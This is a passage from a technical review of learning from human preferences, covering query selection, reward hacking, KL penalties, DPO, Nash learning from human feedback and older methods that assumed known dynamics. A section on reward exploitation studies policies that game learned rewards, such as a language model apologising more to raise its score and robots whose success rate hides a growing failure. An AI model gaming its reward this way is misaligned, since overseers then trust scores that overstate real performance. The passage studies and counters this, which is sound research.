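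Choosing questions can help less when the model is large and pretrained. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared active and random selection on language models with the same number of labels. The active method first picked prompts on which the model was uncertain, then filtered pairs of answers by their difference in reward. Random selection was a strong competitor, possibly because the model's answers were already varied and relevant enough that most pairs were worth labelling. By contrast, *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) found that chosen questions can outperform random ones when fitting the objective of a controller that plans ahead, and can bring the controller's performance closer to that of one trained on more labels.

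*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty to decide what the agent does as well as what the evaluator sees. While labels are still available, the agent plans trajectories with high predicted reward or high model uncertainty. The algorithm then queries the evaluator on pairs of segments that combine high predicted reward with high uncertainty. Like the expected utility of selection, this avoids questions about behaviour that is probably bad.

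They tested the method on ten simulated robot-arm tasks. The following success rates are averages over the whole of training, so they reward fast learning as well as a good final policy:

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| UBP2 | 76.1% |
| UBP2 without its rule for choosing questions | 69.3% |
| Same kind of planning, without any use of uncertainty | 62.6% |
| MRN, an earlier method without planning | 61.6% |
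| RUNE, an earlier method that explores where reward models disagree | 60.8% |

The rule for choosing questions accounts for roughly half of the gain over planning without uncertainty, or about seven percentage points. On difficult tasks, it also beat choosing questions by disagreement alone. Results varied a lot between runs on some tasks. A program answered every question without errors, but people may find pairs of good segments harder to judge because the segments differ less.

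### How a policy exploits the learned reward

Training a policy on a learned reward favours behaviour that the reward model scores highly, including behaviour that it overrates. Suppose 100 ways of behaving all have a true value of 5, and the reward model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 7.5 on average. A policy that picks the behaviour with that estimate will appear to have improved by half, though its true value is still 5.

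The errors also grow during training because the policy moves towards outputs that were rare or absent when people gave feedback, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model for a language model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A policy can exploit this by apologising more, even if its answers don't improve.

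Researchers measure the problem by scoring the policy with a second reward model that is not used in training. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) discusses an experiment in which Gao and colleagues tracked both models' scores as the policy moved away from its starting point. They repeated this with reward models of several sizes, and a gap opened between the two scores in every case. With enough training, the second model's score can start to fall while the score from the model used in training keeps rising.

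That test can miss failures. *CriticHack* (2026) studied robots trained on rewards from a visual model, in tasks where the robot had to identify an object by its position or colour. The simulator recorded what happened, independently of the reward. Task success rose during training, but so did one type of failure, so anyone who checked only the success rate would have thought training was going well.

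### Fresh labels and penalties

The most direct remedy for reward exploitation is to keep collecting labels during training. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all their labels at the start, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. New labels help only if people can recognise the exploit in the behaviour they are shown, and labelling takes people's time for as long as the policy keeps changing.

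*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* updates the reward model using the policy's internal activations. In an illustration with 16 answers, these activations distinguished the eight that exploited the reward from the eight normal ones. Sixteen answers are too few to show how reliably the activations would distinguish new kinds of exploit.

If no new labels are available, the algorithm can penalise uncertainty. In the four-candidate example, before the evaluator has compared C with A, C has an average score of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 4.3. Subtracting one standard deviation gives C a score of 1.2, so the agent should choose A, which scores 5 under every candidate. UBP2 instead adds a bonus for uncertainty. Both approaches can be right, because C is worth asking about next but risky to act on when nobody will check the result.

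*PIRA* (2025) concludes from earlier studies that combining several reward models gives only partial protection. One reason may be that models trained on the same answers can share the same mistake. If people happened to prefer the answers with apologies in most of the training pairs, every model could learn to reward apologies, leaving no disagreement between them to penalise.

A third option is to penalise the policy for drifting away from known behaviour. The usual objective is

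average learned reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is a reference policy, often the one from before training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies' choices differ. If the reference policy chose an action 1% of the time and the new policy always chooses it, the penalty in that state is 4.6β. The calculation is the same whether the action is an exploit or a real improvement. This fits *PIRA*'s assessment that such constraints limit reward hacking but often stop the model from reaching its full potential. *PIRA* offers an alternative of its own, so it has some reason to stress these weaknesses.

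Preferences can also be used to repair a designer's faulty reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares trajectories from a safe reference policy with those from a policy that maximises the current reward. Early on, people nearly always prefer the reference policy. In one test environment, training with the ordinary cross-entropy loss therefore raised the reward for everything the reference policy did, without limit. The agent then overvalued familiar actions and stopped exploring possibly better ones. The paper's own method did substantially better. When the current reward ranks a pair wrongly, the method mainly lowers the reward of the trajectory people rejected, so the agent still has a reason to try actions that nobody has judged yet.

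## Learning a policy without a reward function

An algorithm can skip learning a reward function and adjust the policy directly until its behaviour matches the evaluator's judgements. Early methods of this kind searched among policies with at most about a hundred parameters. Newer ones use the policy's action probabilities as the scores in the Bradley–Terry model, an approach that works with neural networks of any size.

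### A probability for every policy

In 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, assumed that the evaluator has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever trajectory looks more like it. Both trajectories start in the same state and cover only part of the task. For a candidate policy θ, let d(τ, θ) be the average distance between τ and the trajectories that θ produces from the same start. The distance between two trajectories is the sum, over all steps, of the gap between their states and the gap between their actions. The probability of an answer is then

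P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂ | θ) = Φ( (d(τ₂, θ) − d(τ₁, θ)) / κ )

where κ measures how noisy the evaluator is. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. Suppose κ is 1 and τ₁ is at distance 2 from a candidate's behaviour, while τ₂ is at distance 3. This candidate predicts τ₁ ≻ τ₂ with a probability of Φ(1), or 84%. A candidate equally far from both predicts it with 50%, so the answer τ₁ ≻ τ₂ counts in favour of the first candidate.

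The algorithm multiplies such probabilities over all the answers to get a distribution over policies, as with reward functions. It draws many policies from this distribution and keeps the most probable one. It also uses the distribution to choose questions. One rule is to draw two policies and, if their trajectories differ enough, show them to the evaluator. A slower rule is to estimate how much each possible question would change the distribution.

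Wilson and colleagues tested the method on four simulated control tasks. On mountain car, 50 questions chosen by the slower rule worked as well as more than 500 random ones. On acrobot, 25 random questions were enough to find the target policy, which left little to improve. On a bicycle-balancing task, the rules made little difference.

The method depends on the distance measure, and Wirth and colleagues point out that a meaningful one is hard to define in many domains, especially if states have many dimensions or are not continuous. Measuring a position in centimetres instead of metres makes it count a hundred times as much. A robot that goes round an obstacle on the left counts as far from a target policy that goes round on the right, even if both routes are equally good. The tests could not reveal such problems, because the simulated evaluator used the same distance measure as the algorithm.

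Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, returned to the idea with a less rigid measure, comparing which states two trajectories visit instead of matching them step by step. They pull the policy towards a set of preferred trajectories. Somebody still has to choose how to measure the similarity of two states. Their agent also receives rewards from the environment, so the preferences guide its exploration but don't replace the reward.

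### Racing candidate policies

In *Preference-based Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues compared policies with each other, which removed the need for a distance measure. Their evolutionary algorithm generates a group of policies, keeps the best few, and varies them to create the next group. One policy beats another if its trajectories win more than half of their comparisons, with an incomparable pair counting as half a win for each policy.

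The "race" keeps a confidence interval around every win rate and stops comparing two policies once the interval excludes 50%, so closely matched policies need more comparisons. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, it takes about 185 independent comparisons to be 95% sure that a policy with an observed win rate of 60% is the better one. Seven policies form 21 pairs, so a group this closely matched could require almost 4,000 comparisons.

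The next group needs new comparisons because, as Wirth and colleagues note, racing can't reuse old answers for new policies. Methods that learn a utility function or use Wilson's distribution keep learning from every earlier answer. Racing therefore suits problems where a program can compare trajectories. In the cancer simulation, a program applied the partial order from the earlier sections, and each method trained on up to 10,000 simulated treatments. No competing method did better than racing on both toxicity and tumour size.

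Policies can also beat each other in a cycle, which leaves no clear winner. Busa-Fekete and colleagues therefore ranked policies by how many others each one beat.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed a method for language models, usually shortened to DPO, that fits a policy with a single loss function. The state is a prompt x and the action is a complete answer y. The derivation starts from the objective in the previous section, which is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy π₀. For any reward function r, the policy that maximises this objective is

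π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy is therefore the reference policy with more weight on answers that have a high reward. The normalising term Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is impractical. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

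The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers. Both answers have the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term β log Z(x), and it cancels. If y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ is the rejected one, the loss for a trainable policy π is

loss = − Σ log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) )

where σ is the logistic function. This is the usual cross-entropy loss, with the reward replaced by how much more probable the policy has made an answer.

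For example, suppose β is 0.5 and the reference policy gives the preferred answer a probability of 10% and the rejected one 20%. Training starts from the reference policy, so both ratios are 1, the lead is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Later, the policy gives the preferred answer 20% and the rejected one 10%. The ratios are now 2 and 0.5, and the lead is

0.5 × (log 2 − log 0.5) = 0.69

The model therefore predicts the evaluator's choice with a probability of 67%, and the loss falls to 0.41.

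Each update makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. The size of the update is proportional to the probability the model assigns to the wrong choice, which is 50% at the start of the example and 33% later. Rafailov and colleagues found that a language model could degenerate without this weighting.

"Direct Preference Optimization" also proves, under mild assumptions, that writing the reward in this form does not limit which preferences or best policies it can represent. Reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same best policy, and the formula can represent at least one function from every such family.

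### Contrastive preference learning

The normalising terms cancel only because both answers start from the same prompt. Two segments of a robot's behaviour pass through different states, and each state has its own term. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by assuming that people judge segments by regret. In a delivery game designed by Knox and colleagues, regret described people's choices better than partial return did. Under this assumption, a segment's score is the sum of its optimal advantages, and each advantage already has the value of its state subtracted.

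They use an objective that rewards both high returns and varied choices of action, with a constant α that sets the weight on variety. The best policy for this objective satisfies

π*(a | s) = exp(A*(s, a) / α)

so the optimal advantage A*(s, a) equals α log π*(a | s). Substituting this into the regret model gives a loss that contains only the policy:

loss = − Σ log σ( α Σ⁺ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) − α Σ⁻ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) )

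The sum Σ⁺ is over the steps of the preferred segment, and Σ⁻ is over those of the rejected one. The algorithm doesn't fit a reward or value function, and it can train the policy without running it.

In the small environment, suppose the evaluator prefers Start, Right, Goal to Start, Left, End. The current policy goes right from Start 60% of the time and from Right to Goal 70% of the time, so it produces the preferred trajectory with probability 0.42. It produces the other with probability 0.40, since End is the only option from Left. Without discounting and with α = 1, the model predicts the evaluator's choice with probability 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.40), or 51%, and the loss is 0.67. If training raises both percentages to 90%, the prediction becomes 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.10), or 89%, and the loss falls to 0.12.

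Once the objective includes a reference policy, DPO is the special case in which each segment is a single step from the same state. The policy's probabilities must add up to 1 in every state, which rules out the undetermined constant that can ruin a learned reward when episodes vary in length. Hejna and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons are enough to recover the best policy if the evaluator follows the regret model. The proof doesn't cover evaluators who judge by partial return or by how the current policy would continue.

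### When preferences form a cycle

DPO and contrastive preference learning both give each option a score, so neither can represent circular preferences. A group of people can have such preferences even if none of its members does. In an example adapted from Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, a language model can give one of three answers, called Rock, Paper and Scissors. Each of three groups of people has one firm preference and chooses at random between the other pairs:

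| Group | Share of people | Firm preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | Paper over Rock |
| 2 | 34% | Rock over Scissors |
| 3 | 34% | Scissors over Paper |

Overall, Paper beats Rock in 66% of comparisons, Rock beats Scissors in 67%, and Scissors beats Paper in 67%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each pair gives Rock the highest score, though its lead over Scissors is only about 0.013. A policy that maximises the score always answers Rock, even though most people prefer Paper to Rock. If the first group grew to 35% and the other two shrank equally, Paper would have the highest score and the policy would always answer Paper instead.

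Munos and colleagues instead train a preference model, which takes two answers as input and predicts which one people will prefer. They then look for the policy

π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that an answer from π beats an answer from π′. This defines a game between two policies, and its solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing policy. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent. In the example, it answers Rock 34% of the time, Paper 34% and Scissors 32%, and these percentages change only gradually with the sizes of the groups.

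Munos and colleagues consider this mixture better aligned with the diversity of people's preferences. However, it doesn't tailor answers to individuals, and a member of the first group gets Rock as often as Paper. The usual penalty for diverging from a reference policy also reduces the contrast. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that chooses at random, the policy trained on Bradley–Terry scores would answer Rock 38% of the time, Scissors 33% and Paper 29%.

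Another argument for the preference model is that, with enough data, its predictions don't depend on which pairs people compared. Bradley–Terry scores do depend on this when preferences are circular. If most comparisons were between Rock and Scissors, Rock would get a higher score simply because it was compared more often with the option it beats.

### Finding the equilibrium

In Rock-Paper-Scissors, an algorithm that always trains the best reply to its latest policy cycles from Rock to Paper to Scissors and back to Rock. An older solution is to train against a mixture of all past policies. The average policy then approaches the equilibrium, but storing many copies of a large language model takes a lot of memory.

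Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues propose, needs only the current policy and the reference policy. It mixes them to form an opponent and then shifts probability towards answers that beat this opponent:

opponent(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 − ητ) × π₀(y)^(ητ)

new π(y) ∝ opponent(y) × exp( η P(y ≻ opponent) )

Here η is the step size and τ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference policy. For policies with a separate probability for each answer, and with suitable step sizes, the KL divergence between the equilibrium of the penalised game and the policy after T steps is provably at most 8 / (τ²(T + 1)). The latest policy converges, so there is no need to average over earlier ones. Halving τ quadruples the bound, so a weaker penalty gives a looser guarantee.

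They tried a version for neural networks on summarising text, with another language model as the judge. The choice of opponent made a large difference:

| Opponent during training | Win rate against a model trained on a learned reward |
|---|---|
| The current policy | 48.9% |
| A mixture with a weight of 0.125 on the original model | 59.8% |
| The original model only | 14.8% |

The policy trained only against the original model beat that model 94% of the time but lost to nearly every other model. Munos and colleagues warn that the comparison with reward-based training isn't fair, because they did not tune the methods thoroughly and the preference model and the reward model may differ in quality.

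*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes a related method, SPPO. In each round, the current policy writes several answers to a prompt, a preference model estimates how often each would beat the policy's other answers, and training makes the winners more probable. The proof of convergence applies to the average of the policies from all rounds. *S-SPPO* (2026) reports that training can become unstable when the preference model strongly favors one of two answers that mean the same thing. To address this, it adjusts the training for similarity in meaning.

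*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the idea to image generators, with an extra penalty that keeps each new policy close to the previous one. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) looks for the equilibrium among a sample of the policy's answers to each prompt. This requires no training of the policy, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers (16 answers form 120 pairs).

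### Data and computation on robot tasks

One reason to learn a policy directly is simplicity. Hejna and colleagues compared their method, contrastive preference learning, with P-IQL, which fits a reward function, two value functions and a policy. On simulated robot-arm tasks with camera images, P-IQL had 9.6 million parameters and took 16.5 hours to train, while contrastive preference learning had 2.1 million and took 10.2 hours. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) gives two more reasons to avoid learning a reward first: the partial return model may describe people's preferences poorly, and the reinforcement learning that follows can be computationally difficult.

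The performance of the two approaches depends on the number of comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons and numerical states instead of images, Hejna and colleagues' method beat the earlier methods on five of six tasks. With images, it was about level with P-IQL. Its advantage was larger when a program labelled every possible pair of 2,500 segments, but that requires more than three million comparisons, which people could supply only indirectly, by ranking the segments. The simulated evaluator also judged segments by regret, as the method assumes.

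The 2026 tests by Taranovic and colleagues, described earlier, used far fewer labels and gave a different result. With 500 comparisons, contrastive preference learning did worse than P-IQL and Preference Transformer, and with 50 it did worse than imitation without preferences. PAWS, the most successful method in those tests, combines a fitted score with weighted imitation, so it belongs partly to both approaches.

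Hejna and colleagues also used 100 or 500 human comparisons to train two simulated robots, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper. Higher scores are better:

| Robot and data | Human comparisons | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | Contrastive preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, including expert behaviour | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, behaviour from earlier training | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
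| Hopper, including expert behaviour | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, behaviour from earlier training | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

Direct learning did well when the data included expert behaviour and worse otherwise, most clearly on the second walker task. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the labels for that task may not have followed the regret model, because one person had produced them using a planned set of rules. Their method also needed more labels than were available, so they first trained a model to predict which of two whole segments a person would prefer and used it to label many more pairs. This extra model didn't score single steps, but its errors could still affect the policy.

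These results favour fitting some kind of score first when only a few hundred comparisons are available. Learning the policy directly becomes more attractive when each segment is compared many times or when computing power is the main constraint.

Direct learning can work even when some labels are wrong. Vatsa and colleagues fine-tune policies that produce a movement by gradually removing noise, so their version of DPO adds up the log-probability ratios of all the noise-removal steps. It treats each comparison as ruling out some policies, but cautiously, so that a wrong label is less likely to exclude the right policy. On long robot manipulation tasks, it outperformed competing methods and still worked well with 30% of the labels corrupted.

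### Behaviour outside the data

Both approaches can go wrong on behaviour that nobody has judged. A policy trained on a learned reward tries new behaviour and may settle on behaviour that the reward model scores too highly. A direct method with a fixed set of comparisons doesn't explore during training, but its loss may not prevent the policy from making unjudged actions more likely.

In the DPO example, the loss fell to 0.41 when the policy gave the preferred answer a probability of 20% and the rejected one 10%. The loss would be the same at 2% and 1%, because it depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. The policy could then give the other 97% to answers that do not appear in the data.

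Contrastive preference learning has the same weakness. Hejna and colleagues reduce it by multiplying the rejected segment's sum by a constant λ between 0 and 1. For a comparison of two actions with α = 1 and λ = 0.5, the loss is 0.95 if the preferred and rejected actions have probabilities of 20% and 10%, and 1.79 if they have probabilities of 2% and 1%. The loss therefore favors policies that stay close to the recorded actions. This is useful when unfamiliar actions are dangerous, but it also makes the policy less likely to try better ones.

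A reward model can score new behaviour, but this helps only while its scores are accurate. Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalises outside its training data compared with learning from an explicit reward function.

### Language models

A language model's answer can be treated as a single action, so the simplest form of DPO applies without assigning credit to steps. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as much simpler to implement and more stable to train than reward-based methods. In the original experiments, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than reward-based training and did at least as well on summarising and single-turn dialogue. Those experiments used models with up to 6 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the much larger models that companies train now.

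In reward-based training, the model keeps writing new answers and each one is scored, whereas basic DPO learns only from answers that people have already compared. Methods such as SPPO narrow this gap by using a preference model to judge new answers in every round. *S-SPPO* reports instability that shows errors in this model can also disrupt training. Treating the whole answer as one action also hides which parts were good, and variants of DPO that compare individual steps try to recover that information.

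## Discrete spaces and known dynamics: why early methods needed them and what replaced them

When a language model adds a word to its answer, the next state is the old text with the new word at the end. The effect of a robot's action is harder to predict because it can depend on friction, a worn gear or the weight of a cup. Many preference-based methods from before 2016 avoided this difficulty by assuming that a transition model was already available, or that the possible states and actions were few enough to list. Later methods dropped these assumptions, but they usually needed more experience or more labels, or were less stable.

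### What it means to know the dynamics

An algorithm can have very different kinds of access to its environment:

| Access | What the algorithm can do |
|---|---|
| Known transition probabilities | Calculate the average outcome of any action without trying it |
| A simulator that can start in any state | Try any action in any state, as often as needed |
| A simulator or robot that can only be run | Observe the trajectories that its own policies produce |
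| A fixed dataset | Study transitions that somebody recorded earlier |

Suppose that in the small environment from the first section, moving right from Start succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise leads to End. If the algorithm knows the probabilities, it can use the 0.6 directly. If it has a simulator that can start in any state, it can estimate the probability from 100 attempts with a standard error of about 0.05, and it can also place the agent in Right and try both moves from there. If it can only run episodes in the environment, the amount of evidence depends on how often the policy moves right. An agent that does so 10% of the time reaches Right in about 6 of 100 episodes. A dataset in which the agent never moved right from Start contains no evidence about where that move leads.

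The 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues calls preference-based approximate policy iteration model-free, but also lists it among the methods that need a model. Both descriptions make sense because the algorithm never uses transition probabilities but does need a simulator that can start in any state, and building one usually requires a model.

### Where the assumptions entered

Some methods stored a separate number for every case. Every-visit preference Monte Carlo, for example, looked for states that two trajectories shared and kept one value for each combination of a state and two actions. A two-link arm's state has two angles and two speeds. Dividing each into ten intervals gives 10,000 states, and three actions form three pairs, so the method would store 30,000 values. At the same resolution, an arm with six joints would have a trillion states, and two trajectories would hardly ever share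 one.

Approximate policy iteration could handle continuous states because it used classifiers, which can generalise between similar states. But it trained one classifier for every pair of actions, so it needed a small set of actions. A robot with two motors and 17 force levels for each has 289 possible actions and would need 41,616 classifiers.

The same algorithm had to start its roll-outs in many different states. As Wirth explains, it ignored everything the agent did after the first action, so it could learn about a state only by starting there. It also threw away its training examples after each policy update.

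Methods that scored states needed a transition model for a different reason. The agent had to predict which state each action would lead to. The survey describes a method by Sugiyama and colleagues that learned from trajectory preferences but also had to predict next states. It scored the change from one state to the next and valued an action by the average score of the changes it could cause, plus the best score that could follow. This calculation sums over next states and takes a maximum over next actions, so the method needed a transition model and discrete states and actions.

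Planners need a model to work out which movements are possible. Jain and colleagues had people correct the paths that a planner proposed for a robot arm, in tasks such as carrying a glass of water past a laptop. The planner built a tree of possible movements until one branch reached the goal. This kind of planner finds a path, but not necessarily the best one. Gritsenko and Berenson used a related planner with a score they fitted to rankings of trajectories.

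Direct policy search needs no model because it runs each candidate policy and compares the results. But it treats a whole trajectory as a single result and learns nothing from the individual steps. Wirth and colleagues put the practical limit at about a hundred policy parameters. A policy that computes a weighted sum of four features for each of three actions has 12 parameters, and replacing the weighted sums with a small neural network of 64 hidden units raises that to about 500. The search also takes so many runs that researchers usually assumed they had a simulator, although the method would in principle work on a real robot.

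Kupcsik and colleagues, working on a robot that hands over a bottle, reduced the number of runs by fitting a Gaussian process that scored the policy's parameters directly. The algorithm could then reject a candidate without running it. This worked because the policy had few parameters. In 2014, Akrour and colleagues instead learned from a large stock of transitions collected in advance, which the survey considers unrealistic in many applications.

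### The requirements of early methods

These assumptions were common, but no single one was universal. The methods of Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, and of Christiano and colleagues a year later needed none of them. The survey lists these requirements:

| Method | Years | Judgements about | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zucker and colleagues | 2010 | States | Transition model |
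| Akrour and colleagues | 2011, 2012 | Trajectories | Policy with few parameters |
| Fürnkranz and colleagues | 2012 | Actions | Transition model or starts from any state; discrete actions |
| Wilson and colleagues | 2012 | Trajectories | Transition model or starts from any state; policy with few parameters |
| Sugiyama and colleagues | 2012 | Trajectories | Transition model; discrete states and actions |
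| Runarsson and Lucas | 2012, 2014 | States | Transition model |
| Wirth and Fürnkranz, chess | 2012, 2015 | States | Transition model |
| Wirth and Fürnkranz, shared states | 2013 | Trajectories | Discrete states and actions |
| Busa-Fekete and colleagues | 2013, 2014 | Trajectories | Policy with few parameters |
| Jain and colleagues | 2013, 2015 | Trajectories | Transition model |
| Gritsenko and Berenson | 2014 | Trajectories | Transition model |
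| Akrour and colleagues | 2014 | Trajectories | Stored transitions or a policy with few parameters |
| Kupcsik and colleagues | 2015 | Trajectories | Policy with few parameters |
| Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann | 2016 | Trajectories | None of these |
| Christiano and colleagues | 2017 | Trajectories | None of these |

Methods from before 2016 needed some knowledge of the dynamics much more often than they needed discrete spaces. Of the 13 methods, six needed a transition model, and two more needed either a model or a simulator that could start from any state. Only three needed discrete actions, and two needed discrete states.

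### Continuous states and actions

One replacement for a table is a set of kernel features. The designer or the algorithm picks some states c₁, c₂ and so on as centres, and each feature measures how close the current state is to one centre:

φᵢ(s) = exp(−‖s − cᵢ‖² / 2h²)

The width h determines how far away a judgement about one state affects the scores of others. The feature is 1 at the centre, 0.61 at distance h and 0.14 at distance 2h, so raising the score of one state also raises the scores of its neighbours. The score is still a weighted sum of features, so fitting it stays simple, but it can be a complicated nonlinear function of the state.

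Wirth and colleagues placed the centres at states the agent had visited. For acrobot, the two-link arm, they used 300 features instead of 10,000 table entries. The disadvantage is that someone has to choose h. In states far from every centre, all the features are close to 0, so the score is too, whatever the evaluator thinks of those states.

The actions came from a Gaussian process policy, which gives a mean and a spread for the action in each state, such as a torque of 0.3, give or take 0.1. The agent samples its action from this distribution, so the algorithm never has to list the possible actions. Fitting these policies took most of the computing time.

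Neural networks later took over both jobs and learned their own features. According to the survey, this made larger problems possible but required many more preferences. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for each robot task. The 2016 experiments used 16 to 41 simulated comparisons, but their tasks were easier.

### Reusing transitions without a model

The 2016 method repeats four steps:

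1. Fit a utility function to all the preferences so far.
2. Improve the policy, using every transition the agent has ever observed.
3. Run the new policy to collect ten trajectories.
4. Ask the evaluator to compare the most promising new trajectory with the best one so far.

In step 1, a trajectory's score is a weighted sum of its features, which are summed over its states with discounting. The algorithm can read these features from the recorded trajectory. Inverse reinforcement learning, which inspired this step, instead compares the average features that policies produce, which depend on the dynamics.

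Wirth and colleagues fitted the weights in two ways. The first was a linear program that kept each weight between −1 and 1 and counted a wrongly ranked pair twice as heavily as a correctly ranked one. It took less than 0.1 seconds. The second, a Bayesian method that sampled many possible weights, took 80 to 150 seconds and was not consistently better.

Step 2 is what makes old experience reusable. A stored transition (s, a, s′) records that action a in state s led to state s′. Neither a new policy nor a new utility function changes that fact. The algorithm estimates the value of each action from the relation

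Q(s, a) ≈ U(s) + γ Q(s′, a′)

where U is the current utility function and a′ is an action that the current policy would choose in s′. Whenever the utility or the policy changes, the algorithm recomputes U(s) and draws a new a′. It can do both without running the environment.

For example, suppose the agent moved from Start to Right when its policy was to go to Dead end next. The stored move was worth 0. If the agent later learns to go from Right to Goal, the same stored move is worth 5, and the agent doesn't have to return to Start to update the value. Wirth's later version draws four different next actions for each transition because a single draw gives a noisy estimate.

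The algorithm then fits a new policy to the recorded actions, giving each the weight

exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / η)

where V(s) is a baseline value for the state. With η = 1, an action worth 1 more than the baseline gets a weight of 2.7, and one worth 1 less gets 0.37. The algorithm chooses η so that the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one stays below a limit. The limit prevents the policy from settling on one behaviour too early, so its trajectories remain varied enough to give the evaluator something to compare.

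When the utility function changes, the latest policy may be worse than an earlier one by the new standard, a problem that ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't have. Wirth therefore re-evaluates all the earlier policies after each update and starts the next improvement from the best of them.

On acrobot, the method reached a median score of −211.3 after 15 iterations, compared with −385.2 for every-visit preference Monte Carlo in the same set-up. The arm therefore reached its goal in roughly 211 steps instead of 385. The 2016 method used only 16 comparisons, but it also ran 150 trajectories of up to 500 steps.

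An error-free simulated evaluator answered all the questions. The result comes from ten runs. A random policy rarely reaches the goal within 500 steps, so Wirth and colleagues made sure that each run produced a preference within the first three iterations. The two methods also differ in several ways, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of reusing transitions.

### Relabelling experience when the reward changes

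Christiano and colleagues used on-policy learning, which updates the policy only from behaviour the current policy has just produced. The latest reward model assigns rewards to each batch of experience, which is then discarded, so old rewards do little harm. However, the agent needs a great deal of new experience.

Off-policy learning stores old transitions in a replay buffer and trains on them many times, which can cause errors if the rewards change. Suppose an early reward model gave a certain arm movement a reward of +1, and the evaluator's new answers lower it to −1. If 99 of every 100 stored copies of the movement still carry the old reward, their average is 0.98, and the agent continues to learn that the movement is good.

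*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) solved this by recalculating the reward of every stored transition each time the reward model changed. The 2016 method had already done so, but with hand-chosen features on small problems. *PEBBLE* combined the recalculation with neural networks and soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm that rewards varied behaviour as well as high returns.

The first questions are a separate problem, because an untrained agent mostly twitches at random and its clips are hard to tell apart. PEBBLE therefore begins with a period of exploration without any labels. The agent earns

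r(s) = log ‖s − sₖ‖

where sₖ is the k-th closest state in the replay buffer. A state at distance 2 from this neighbour earns 0.69, while one at distance 0.1 earns −2.3, so the agent seeks out unfamiliar states. By the time the evaluator sees the first clips, they show a wider range of behaviour. The exploration takes extra steps in the environment, and the distance depends on how somebody has scaled the state variables. On a real robot, seeking out unfamiliar states could also be dangerous.

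Lee and colleagues report that PEBBLE outperformed earlier preference-based methods on walking and robot-arm tasks. Tests by Metcalf and colleagues give a more mixed picture. They compared PEBBLE with PrefPPO, an on-policy method based on the work of Christiano and colleagues. The table shows performance as a share of what training on the true reward achieved, with a simulated evaluator that made no errors:

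| Task | Comparisons | PrefPPO | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 50 | 51% | 21% |
| Two-legged walking | 500 | 95% | 74% |
| Four-legged walking | 50 | 68% | 38% |
| Four-legged walking | 500 | 80% | 56% |
| Running | 50 | 50% | 35% |
| Running | 500 | 62% | 86% |
| Pressing a button | 2,500 | 14% | 37% |
| Pressing a button | 10,000 | 18% | 66% |

A higher share doesn't necessarily mean that the robot walks better, because the two methods use different learning algorithms, which may perform differently on the true reward. But PEBBLE did lose a larger share than PrefPPO when it had few labels for a walking task. Relabelling keeps the stored rewards consistent with the reward model, but it can't correct a model trained on too few comparisons. On the button task, a third of the performance was still missing even with 10,000 comparisons.

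### Learning from fixed datasets

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent doesn't interact with the environment during training. The algorithm receives recorded transitions, and an evaluator compares segments of them. This suits fields such as driving and medicine, where plenty of recordings exist and experiments are risky. Several methods from earlier sections, including Preference Transformer, contrastive preference learning and PAWS, can learn this way.

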